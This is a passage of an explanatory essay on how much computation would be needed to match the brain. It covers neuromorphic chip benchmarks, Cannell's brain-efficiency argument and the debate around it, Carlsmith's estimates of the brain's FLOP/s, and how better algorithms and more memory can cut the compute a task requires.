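|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily overlapping patterns, low penalty | 5,550 ms | 101 ms | 3.5 J | 15.1 J |
| Heavily overlapping patterns, high penalty | 3,862 ms | 102 ms | 2.0 J | 15.5 J |
| Less overlap, low penalty | 205 ms | 100 ms | 0.5 J | 23.1 J |
| Less overlap, high penalty | 191 ms | 103 ms | 0.3 J | 26.5 J |

In these tests the GPU was 2 to 55 times faster, and Loihi 2 used 4 to 88 times less energy. Raising the penalty reduced the number of active units, which saved energy on Loihi 2 but not on the GPU. Loihi 2 also rebuilt many of the images less accurately, so the chips weren't compared at equal quality.

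The energy figures exclude the power each system draws when idle, which matters more for the slower system because it runs for longer. If Loihi 2's system drew 3 watts when idle and the GPU's drew 20, the totals in the first test would be about 20 joules for Loihi 2 and 17 for the GPU, and Loihi 2's advantage would disappear.

Other tests have found large energy savings, often with some loss of accuracy. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), Loihi 2 controlled a robot using 12.3% as much energy above idle as a GPU, but its average position error on random movements was 8 centimetres larger. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) reports a 126-fold energy saving over a V100S GPU, also above idle, for a network that detects faults in machinery from sound. That network occupied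 only 74 of Loihi 2's small cores, so it probably left most of the GPU unused.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports the largest gains in speed and energy use. Loihi 2 ran the full worm network 1,211 times faster than a small NVIDIA computer and used less than a two-thousandth of the energy. But the NVIDIA computer was running NEURON, a general simulator for detailed models of neurons, so much of the gap could come from the software.

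GPUs have also won some comparisons on energy. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny found in 2018 that GPUs beat the neuromorphic hardware of the time on speed and energy when simulating a densely connected piece of cortex, as cited in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025). *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates that spotting faults in laser-printed metal takes 0.6 microjoules per decision on a GPU, 0.82 on Loihi and 22 on SpiNNaker2. These estimates were calculated from published energies per operation, not measured.

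Such calculations depend heavily on whether they include the energy used to fetch data from memory. *STEP* (2025) assumes 0.9 picojoules for the addition a spike requires and 4.6 for the multiplication and addition in an ordinary network, so a spike appears to use about a fifth as much energy. But it also assumes 3.12 picojoules for each bit fetched from memory, or about 25 for an 8-bit weight. With memory included, its spiking network used more energy than an ordinary network with low-precision numbers.

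Together, the results suggest that neuromorphic chips save energy when few units are active, the network fits in memory on the chip, and inputs arrive one at a time. Brains work in similar conditions, so the results support the idea that sparse activity and local memory help explain the brain's low power use. But the results concern energy per operation and don't show how many operations a task needs.

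### Missing chemistry or missing software?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that copying the brain's electrical signals will never be enough to reproduce its abilities. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for all its known abilities and that people can implement in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources. She argues that artificial neural networks, including spiking ones, can be implemented with realistic resources but don't account for all the brain's known abilities, because they leave out the chemistry that brains use to learn and to process signals. A description of every relevant molecule might account for those abilities, but would take far too much computation to run.

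Chirimuuta expects no description in between to work, because efficient signalling is hard to transfer to a different material. A forearm used for signalling carries one bit per position if only "up" and "down" count, and flags or lamps could easily replace it. If every angle counts, the arm carries much more information, but the code is harder to transfer to anything that moves differently. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so evolution should have favoured signalling that exploits every useful property of living cells. Moving such a system to silicon would take enormously more resources. She concludes that human-like AGI isn't feasible on digital hardware, and that the only feasible route is through synthetic biology.

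The argument gives a good reason to expect the brain's chemistry to do some of its information processing, but it doesn't show that a machine would have to imitate the chemistry to get the same results. A digital counter can replace an analog one without reproducing how charge builds up on a capacitor. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model needs, and cites an extremely simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. She also says that someone still needs to estimate how much computation the chemistry would take. Her conclusion is about machines that approximate the brain's own algorithms and have consciousness and understanding. She allows that digital networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence, so her argument sets no lower limit on task-equivalent compute.

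Using living tissue doesn't automatically give a computer the brain's efficiency, either. In August 2026, Cortical Labs and its partners switched on a rack of 20 computers in Singapore that contain living neurons. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the power as about 25 watts per computer, and *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) puts the total at 16 million human neurons. That comes to about 30 microwatts per neuron, more than 100,000 times the brain's average. Presumably nearly all of this power goes to the equipment around the cells.

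People who work with neuromorphic chips tend to blame software and training methods instead. Neckar and colleagues say that only experts who understood the circuits could use earlier analog and mixed systems, because programmers had to set individual neurons and synapses. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) explains that standard tools can train a spiking network, but slowly and with a lot of memory, because they have to keep track of every time step. Many researchers therefore train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one. The robot controller lost accuracy in this conversion, and its designers think better conversion settings would recover some of it.

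Training on the chip itself could help. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart. It succeeded less often than an ordinary processor, but used less than a thousandth of the energy per successful training run.

The software explanation fits small tasks well. The language model kept its accuracy at Loihi 2's precision, so the chip's simple arithmetic didn't limit the model. The two explanations are harder to separate for a whole brain, because nobody has a program that would give Hala Point a monkey's abilities, and we don't know whether such a program could leave out the brain's chemistry.

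## Did evolution make the brain an efficient computer?

Evolution probably made the brain very energy-efficient, but there is much less evidence that the brain does its tasks with few operations. A computer can be efficient in one way and wasteful in another. It can get many operations from each joule, fit them into a small space, deliver answers quickly, or need few operations to do a job well. A calculator that added 500,000 to a number by counting up one at a time would perform 500,000 operations where one would do, even if each count took very little energy.

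Two of these kinds of efficiency determine how much energy a task takes:

energy for a task = operations for the task × energy per operation.

A brain could therefore save energy by using fewer operations or by using cheaper ones.

### Why we'd expect brains to save energy

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which an animal has to get from food. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) puts the brain's power density at ten times that of the rest of the body. A mutation that let a brain do the same job with fewer spikes or less wiring would leave the animal more energy for growing and breeding, so we'd expect selection to favour it.

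Much of the brain's anatomy and activity fits this expectation. According to *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (2019), the layout of brain areas keeps the wiring between them short. The paper adds that limited energy can explain why many cortical neurons fire rarely and why their synapses often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. The synapses it studied also conveyed as much information as possible per unit of energy. The researchers note that this could be a coincidence, and suggest comparing related species to see whether efficiency improved as they evolved.

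In the eye, saving energy probably saves operations too. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (2013) estimates that the retina reduces 36 gigabits of visual data a second to 20 megabits, so the rest of the brain has 1,800 times less to process.

If each spike takes less energy, an animal can fire more of them. *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* (2018) rejects Lennie's estimate of how much of the brain can be active at once because it uses the energy per spike in cold-blooded animals, which is much higher than in warm-blooded animals. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) gives an average of about 1 spike per second for cortical neurons, which is six times Lennie's main figure but within the range that Carlsmith uses.

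### Cannell's case for a nearly optimal brain

Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power and a similar limit on cooling. "Conventional" excludes exotic hardware such as superconducting wires. He estimates the minimum power that the brain's wiring and synapses could use and compares it with the 10 watts.

For the wiring, he treats an axon or a metal wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long. Each tile has to spend some energy to pass on a bit, based on Landauer's limit with an allowance for reliability. This comes to about 10⁻¹⁰ joules per bit per metre. His figures imply about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, which carry an average of 10 bits a second:

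10⁹ metres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per bit per metre = 1 watt.

Less reliable signals could reduce this to 0.1 watts.

For the synapses, he assumes that each synaptic operation is equivalent to one multiplication, or a few, at a precision of up to about 8 bits. An analog device needs about 100,000 charge carriers (ions, in a synapse) to be that precise, and each carrier takes at least 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules:

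10⁵ carriers × 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second = 0.16 to 1.6 watts.

Cannell rounds this to between 0.1 and 1 watt. The wiring and synapses together then need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, so a 10-watt brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum. With the more common figure of 20 watts, the brain uses 10 to 100 times the minimum.

The figure for synapses depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits of precision. Cannell chose 8 partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. He accepts that most synapses are less precise, but says that the precise ones use most of the energy. Each bit of precision multiplies the number of carriers by about four. At 4.7 bits, the minimum estimate by Bartol and colleagues, a synapse would need only about 1,000 carriers. The minimum power for all the synapses would then fall to roughly a hundredth of a watt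 or less, and the argument would depend almost entirely on the wiring.

Cannell thinks the brain could be smaller. Ignoring the machinery that keeps cells alive and cool, he estimates that the brain's radius is at most 100 times what its synapses and wires require, and probably about 10 times, which would make its volume about 1,000 times what they require.

The brain is also about a million times slower than a chip, since neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and chips run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell thinks the slowness saves energy, because the same synapses running a thousand times faster would use about 10,000 watts. Ten watts can run either a large network slowly or a small one quickly, and the large one can store more.

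Cannell's case that the brain needs few operations is weaker. He notes that people can recognise a complex image in about a dozen to a hundred steps, and that artificial networks trained on natural images learn to detect much the same simple features as the brain's first visual area. But a process with few steps can still perform an enormous number of operations in each step, and two networks can detect the same features with very different amounts of arithmetic. Cannell says definite claims are difficult here, though he thinks the evidence favours an efficient brain. His claim excludes tasks such as multiplying large numbers, as well as methods people learn from their culture.

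### What evolution had to work with

An engineer building a machine to do the brain's tasks wouldn't have to use living cells. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, calls neurons "feeble" because they run on so little energy, which limits how much information they can carry and how well they can overcome noise. If a brain gains precision by averaging noisy signals, it needs 64 times as many operations to gain three bits, whereas a digital circuit could do one operation on numbers three bits longer.

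Slow neurons can also make it worth wasting operations to save time. Suppose you want to find one entry in a sorted list of a million. You can check the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons in a row. A chip can do this in well under a microsecond. At five milliseconds per comparison, neurons would need a tenth of a second, which could be too long for an animal under attack. They could instead compare all million entries at once, which takes 50,000 times as many operations but finishes in a single step.

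Living tissue also has to grow and repair itself. This mostly takes energy and space, which don't add to the operation count if we exclude self-maintenance from computation. But brain cells die and synapses disappear, and there is no backup copy. If three groups of neurons do the same job so that the animal can survive losing one, the brain performs three times as many operations for that job as one group would.

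The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections. *Biological Anchors* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, reports that Cotra counted about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters in the human genome. That is about one for every 130,000 synapses, even using the lowest commonly cited synapse count, and many genes have nothing to do with the brain. Genes must therefore specify general rules for building circuits, which may produce many connections that a particular job doesn't need and an engineer could remove. Brains also remove synapses as they learn, so we don't know how much of this waste remains in an adult.

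*Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* (2026) notes that limits on space and anatomy prevent every neuron from connecting to every other neuron. If a signal has to pass through three intermediate neurons because there is no room for a direct connection, it takes four synaptic operations instead of one. But the lack of space could also save operations by limiting the number of synapses.

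Evolution can't start a design from scratch, either. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* points out that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution has to establish the parts one at a time, over perhaps a thousand generations each. If a better method needed a tenth of the operations, but the brain could reach it only through several changes that are each harmful alone, evolution would probably never find it.

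The experts Carlsmith consulted drew different lessons from this history. De Schutter said evolution works by adding complexity rather than simplifying. Others expected evolution to recombine simple neurons rather than add complicated computation inside them, which would favour a low estimate of the FLOPs needed per neuron. Both views could be right, since a needlessly complicated circuit can consist of simple neurons.

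### The prize for checking Cannell's numbers

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for serious technical reviews of Cannell's claims. One commenter asked how the brain could be anywhere near a physical limit when a single spike at a synapse uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cells must pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it and updates it, which is much more than passing on one bit. He said a digital circuit that did all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more.

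Another commenter doubted that synaptic events amount to full multiplications. A processor can multiply any two numbers, but a synapse is noisier and its behaviour resembles multiplication only for certain inputs. The commenter compared this to a gas. Simulating the positions of its particles might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the particles perform that many. Cannell answered that a synapse doesn't have to meet a chip's specifications as long as its computational capability is equivalent, and that neuroscience and deep learning both support treating it as a multiplier. This is a reasonable defence of using one or a few FLOPs to *model* a synaptic event, but it doesn't show that the brain's tasks require the event.

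The same commenter also argued that efficient components don't make an efficient whole, and that nobody has shown that human thinking needs all of the brain's synaptic operations. Developers can often remove much of an artificial network with little effect on its behaviour, and the commenter expected the same of brains. Cannell replied that a student's first neural network may waste most of a GPU's arithmetic, yet we still rate the GPU by its FLOP/s. He thinks how well a brain uses its operations is a question about circuits and software. That answers the objection to rating the brain's hardware, but it also means that we can't use the energy calculation to work out how many operations the tasks need. For that he relies on the success of deep learning, which he thinks has copied much of the brain's design.

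The wiring estimate was also disputed. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that chips lose so much energy in their wires because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and engineers use the same voltage for the wires. A wire alone could carry a bit reliably at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the loss is several hundred thousand times higher than necessary. Byrnes thinks it would be very hard, but not impossible, to make chips that avoid this loss. Another participant, spxtr, calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose as little as 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's lower bound was about 10 femtojoules. Cannell's figure therefore isn't a physical limit on wires in general, though the brain's wiring might still be close to the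 best that living tissue can do, since an animal can't grow coaxial cables.

Cannell also argued that a much smaller brain would be hard to cool, illustrating this with the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. A commenter objected that brains and chips lose heat through contact with something cooler. Blood is at most about 2.5°C cooler than the brain, but a machine could use a far colder coolant. Cannell said he meant the formula only as a starting point, and that correcting that part of his argument probably wouldn't change his conclusion much.

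Byrnes, spxtr, Ege Erdil and DaemonicSigil won $150 each. DaemonicSigil had calculated that a bit can be erased reliably with about a fiftieth of the energy Cannell assumed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) explains that the prizes were for new and substantial technical arguments, as judged by Gietelink Oldenziel, a layman in these subjects. They weren't a ruling on who was right. But Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, ended up "much more skeptical" of it and thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

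### Eyes, livers and running robots

We could also compare evolution's other products with ours, as Cotra did. Very rough estimates suggest that a digital camera performs about a thousand times worse than an eye for the power it uses, and that the smallest drones are nearly 300 times as wide as the smallest flying insects. An industrial plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas would have to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, while a liver, which stores energy as fat, might need 12 hours.

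How evolution's designs compare with ours depends heavily on what we measure. Solar panels capture slightly more of the energy in sunlight than plants do, but a panel takes about 8,000 times as long to earn the price of a second panel as the fastest-growing water plants take to double in size. Those plants double in about half a day. At $1 per watt, and with electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun, or about 11 years at five hours a day, to produce electricity worth its price.

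Comparing the brain's energy efficiency with a computer's requires assuming how much computation the brain does, which is what we want to find out. A V100 GPU performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on about 300 watts. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 150 times as much per joule. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP/s, it does only 1.5 times as much. Neither ratio shows whether the brain needs all those operations.

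These comparisons are a weak basis for a correction factor in a forecast. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's correction as a factor of 10 in *Biological Anchors* and roughly 300 in the later retrospective. The comparisons do show that natural selection can produce devices that engineers struggle to match, especially when we count what it takes to make them.

A study of running suggests that we can't judge a whole system by its parts. *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024) compares animals and robots in power, frame, actuation, sensing and control, drawing on dozens of studies, according to CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024). With few exceptions, the engineered parts were at least as good as the biological ones, yet the animals ran much better because their parts worked together better. Similarly, a brain with efficient synapses could still use far more operations than it needs.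 Or the brain's parts might work together so well that an engineer with better components would still struggle to match it.

### Fewer operations or cheaper ones?

Task-equivalent compute depends on how few operations a machine needs to reach a given level of performance. The energy and space per operation affect what the machine costs to run and where it will fit. Speed matters if the task has a deadline, but a chip's steps are far faster than a neuron's.

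In the prize discussion, Byrnes said that even if an AGI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. Cannell replied that at 20 kilowatts each, the world's entire power output could run only about 250 million of them. Power use limits how many machines the world could support, but it doesn't determine how many FLOP/s each one needs.

It is hard to measure how much performance a brain gets from its operations, because different brains do different jobs. According to Cannell, the human neocortex has about 20 billion neurons and the long-finned pilot whale's has 37 billion. If we tested both on human tasks, the whale would seem to get very little from its neurons, but it may use them for things people can't do.

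Selection for saving energy discourages useless operations, since every spike uses energy. But it can also favour a design that needs more operations. Suppose one circuit recognises a face with a billion operations at 20 femtojoules each, and another takes ten billion operations at 1 femtojoule each. An animal would be better off with the second, which uses half the energy despite needing ten times as many operations. The brain looks more like the second circuit, because its signals are slow and noisy but use very little energy. An engineer with plenty of electricity could build the first circuit instead.

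## Could a machine match the brain with far less compute, or would it need far more?

A machine could match the brain with far less compute or need far more, depending on how good its method is compared with the brain's and how much memory it has. Nobody knows the minimum compute needed, and for most tasks nobody knows how to find it.

### Trading compute for better methods and more memory

The Fourier transform is a good example of how much the method matters. It takes a list of measurements, such as a million samples of a sound, and works out how strong each frequency is. The direct method multiplies every sample by a coefficient for every frequency and adds up the results. With n samples and n frequencies, that means n² multiplications and about n² additions. The numbers are complex (each has two parts), so a multiplication and an addition together take 8 FLOPs. For a million points,

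8n² = 8 × 10¹² FLOPs.

The fast Fourier transform first splits the list into odd-numbered and even-numbered samples. Transforming two half-length lists takes half the work of transforming the full one, since 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2, and combining the results takes only a few operations per point. The program keeps splitting, about 20 times in all, until each list has a single entry. Then only the combining is left, at about 5 FLOPs per point for each round of splitting:

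5n log₂ n ≈ 10⁸ FLOPs.

The answers are the same apart from rounding, but the fast method uses 80,000 times fewer FLOPs. At 10⁹ FLOP/s, the fast method takes a tenth of a second, while the direct method takes more than two hours. If we found a device that used the direct method and counted its operations exactly, the count would still be at least 80,000 times higher than the job requires.

Memory can replace computation too. Both of these counts assume that the program looks up its coefficients in a table instead of calculating them each time. In the extreme, a program could look up every answer. A table for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 entries, but one for 32-bit numbers has 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A table of replies to every possible message of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, would have about 10¹⁴³ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.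 Someone would also have to work out every reply beforehand.

Carlsmith's estimates rule out such giant tables, but he notes that less extreme trade-offs could also make it harder to say how many FLOP/s a task needs. Strictly speaking, a minimum number of FLOP/s makes sense only for a given amount of memory.

### Ten variables for thousands of neurons

A machine might need far less compute than the brain, partly because neurons seem to duplicate each other's work. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who describe local networks of thousands of neurons whose activity varies along only about ten dimensions, which neuroscientists call a neural manifold. Ten numbers are therefore enough to describe roughly what all the neurons are doing at a given moment. Markus Meister, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, thinks the brain probably uses many neurons for the same variable because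 one noisy neuron can't represent it reliably, a problem digital computers don't have.

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each. By the usual calculation, it performs 10⁵ to 10⁶ synaptic operations a second. Now suppose a program tracks ten variables instead, and each variable's next value is a weighted sum of all ten. One update takes about 200 FLOPs, so 100 updates a second take 20,000 FLOP/s, which is 5 to 50 times less. The reduction would be greater for a larger network, and smaller if the variables influenced each other in more complicated ways.

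But ten variables might describe what a network does in an experiment without describing everything it can do. Researchers usually give animals very simple tasks, which may need only a few dimensions. The network might use a different ten for another task, or learn through small variations that the ten leave out. Carlsmith thought the reduction in compute could be very large, and this was the topic he most wanted to investigate further.

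For a few small circuits, a computer may be able to reproduce what the neurons do without simulating them. About 30 neurons in a crab's or lobster's stomach produce rhythms that control its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms. Carlsmith suggests that a program might simply generate the rhythm. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to calculate logarithms, sums and products, which a computer can do directly.

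These examples don't show that the rest of the brain is as simple. Eve Marder, an expert on the stomach circuit, points out that the real circuit also transitions smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't reproduce. Researchers may also have succeeded with these circuits because the circuits are unusually easy to model.

### People with parts of the brain missing

A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total. Some of them reportedly have normal or only mildly impaired intelligence. However, some researchers dispute claims that people with the condition can have no symptoms, and it can cause movement problems and severe cognitive impairment.

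Even if the cerebellum were unnecessary, we couldn't reduce the brain's operation count by 80%. The cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. Most of its neurons are small granule cells with relatively few synapses, so the cerebellum may account for a much smaller share of the brain's synaptic operations than of its neurons.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect the outer part of one side of the brain to stop severe seizures. Carlsmith cites Pulsifer and colleagues' (2004) study of 71 such patients, in which IQ changed by less than 15 points for 34 of the 53 patients with scores to compare. Fifteen points is a standard deviation on an IQ test, though, and the other 19 patients changed by at least that much. The changes are also measured from each patient's score before surgery, when the diseased half may already have been contributing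 little.

These cases suggest that many tasks don't need the whole brain. But a machine that has to do *all* of the brain's tasks might not be able to leave regions out, because skills such as calligraphy and neurosurgery may depend heavily on the cerebellum. Carlsmith also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had kept large, useless regions that use a lot of energy. In any case, leaving out half the brain would only halve the estimate, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

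### Running the learning algorithm directly

Steven Byrnes expects much larger reductions in compute from understanding how the brain learns, because a program could then run the same learning algorithm without imitating neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop, which is far quicker than using the laptop to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

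His figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes from adjusting Carlsmith's estimate in three steps:

1. He takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second, leaving out the top of Carlsmith's range because he thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are the better guesses.
2. He allows one FLOP per spike. On one theory that he finds plausible, part of a dendrite responds only when several neighbouring synapses are active together, which a program could check with simple logic.
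3. He thinks that running the learning algorithm directly would save a further factor of perhaps 100.

Together, these would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, which is why he calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. Most of the reduction comes from the third step, a factor of 100 that Byrnes openly says he does not justify. Savings of that size do happen in computing. He describes a nearly perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo games console that needed a 3-gigahertz PC, while cruder emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. But their programmers knew how the console worked, whereas nobody has a complete account of how the brain learns.

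Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. His prediction assumes mature software, three years after it becomes widely known how to build such an AGI. He thinks he is most likely to be badly wrong if researchers miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and use more hardware to make up for it.

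### Two ways to count a retina

The retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, so it should be a good place to find out how much computation a machine could save. Hans Moravec estimated what it would take to do the retina's job with methods from robot vision. He assumed that each of the million cells that send signals to the brain needs ten detections of an edge or movement per second, at 100 calculations each:

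10⁶ cells × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second.

More recently, researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict when these cells fire. Carlsmith estimates how much compute two of these networks would need to model a whole retina, then scales all three estimates up to the brain. He multiplies by about 10³ at the low end, based on the number of neurons, and by 10⁶ at the high end, based on the number of synapses.

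| What the program does | Retina, operations per second | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Detects edges and movement (Moravec) | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Predicts spikes, trained on salamander cells | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Predicts spikes, trained on primate cells | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The estimates for the same piece of tissue differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Moravec's estimate is probably too low for everything the retina does, because the retina also adapts to changes in light, anticipates movement, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The networks may use much more computation than necessary, and the rest of the brain may not depend on exactly when each cell fires. So even for the retina, it isn't clear how much of the activity a machine would have to reproduce.

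### What could make a machine need more

Brain tissue might easily carry out some processes that take a lot of arithmetic to reproduce. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of a single simulated neuron, but when they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the extra arithmetic therefore went into imitating one type of receptor, whose effects in a real cell follow from its physical behaviour.

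But a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. As Carlsmith points out, we might need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a more direct test, teaching a living neuron of this type to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of similar size can. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a lot of useful computation, but Paul Christiano is very sceptical that the test would work.

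Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to think that dendrites add little to the compute needed. Suppose a simple model neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total. If the function takes 10 FLOPs, the neuron uses 1,010 FLOPs. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOPs. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, and Carlsmith puts the largest possible increase at about elevenfold.

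This argument assumes that the simple model processes every input at every time step. If the program only has to handle spikes, the 1,000 inputs might bring just one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would then take about 1,000 times as much compute. A program could avoid most of this by updating only the branch that received the spike, provided the other branches don't change in complicated ways in the meantime.

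Learning could also raise the total. David Dalrymple, another researcher Carlsmith consulted, disagreed with Byrnes and estimated about 1,000 FLOPs per second for each synapse. He assumes that learning depends on about ten interacting variables in each small compartment of a neuron, and that these variables change about 100 times a second. For 10¹⁴ synapses, this gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. His estimate would be much lower for a brain that didn't have to learn or form memories. It also depends on a machine having to learn the way the brain does, whereas Byrnes thinks a machine could learn with less compute.

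### Is the brain close to the best possible?

Christiano told Open Philanthropy that the brain probably does at least one task with a nearly optimal method that uses much of its capacity. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could use vastly less compute than the brain, but not to think it would need more. The brain could still be very wasteful at other tasks. In a 2018 interview, Christiano said that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess much better than a human. He thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better.

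The 1960s computer to which Christiano compared the brain could sort a list almost as efficiently as possible. But in the early 1960s it would probably have used a slow method to calculate Fourier transforms, because James Cooley and John Tukey didn't publish the modern fast one until 1965. This doesn't refute Christiano, who needs only one task like sorting, but it does mean we can't assume the brain's method is nearly optimal just because the brain does a task well. Nobody has yet identified a task that uses most of the brain and shown that no machine could do it with much less compute.

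### Why the minimum is hard to find

Proving that a task *needs* a given amount of computation means ruling out every program that uses less, which is possible for a few simple tasks. Suppose a program sorts a million names by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ different orders. A million names can be in 1,000,000! orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to a million), so in the worst case the program needs at least

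log₂(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.5 million comparisons.

Even this limit applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the list contains whole numbers from one to a million, a program can put each number straight into its own slot without comparing any of them.

It would be much harder to prove anything similar about reviewing a scientific paper, because a proof would need an exact definition of the task, and Carlsmith doesn't try to define the brain's tasks precisely. A machine has to read its inputs, which gives a very weak lower limit. By one estimate, the retina sends the brain 20 megabits a second, so a machine that uses all of this has to read about 600,000 32-bit numbers a second. That is less than a billionth of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the true minimum could be anywhere between the two, or above 10¹⁵.

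A similar argument has been made against Eliezer Yudkowsky's guess that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level general intelligence onto a 286, a PC processor from 1982. According to this argument, the chip couldn't perform even a few operations on every pixel of live video.

For harder problems, computer scientists often rely on unproven assumptions. One of the most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. Solving it means determining whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Much faster methods exist, but the hypothesis is that the worst-case time for any method must still grow exponentially, as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c greater than zero.

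In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) covered the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm is faster than any method whose time grows as 2ᶜⁿ. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer support their conclusions.

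This asymptotic result describes how the time grows as puzzles get larger without limit, so the algorithm may not make any puzzle of practical size easier. An older method takes about 1.31ⁿ steps for a puzzle with n variables. If we take Aaronson's rough formula literally, the new algorithm becomes faster only at around a million variables, when both would need about 10^100,000 steps. We therefore can't use the result to estimate how much computation thinking requires, but it is a good reason to be cautious when someone says that a task must need a certain amount of computation because nobody has found a way to do it with less.

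### The requirement changes as algorithms improve

We can measure how quickly methods are improving, even if we don't know where the improvement will stop. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOPs today would take about 5 × 10²¹ in three years.

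These figures are for total training compute, so we can't simply apply them to the FLOP/s needed to run a finished system. They also come from tasks that AI can already do, and progress may be faster or slower on other tasks.

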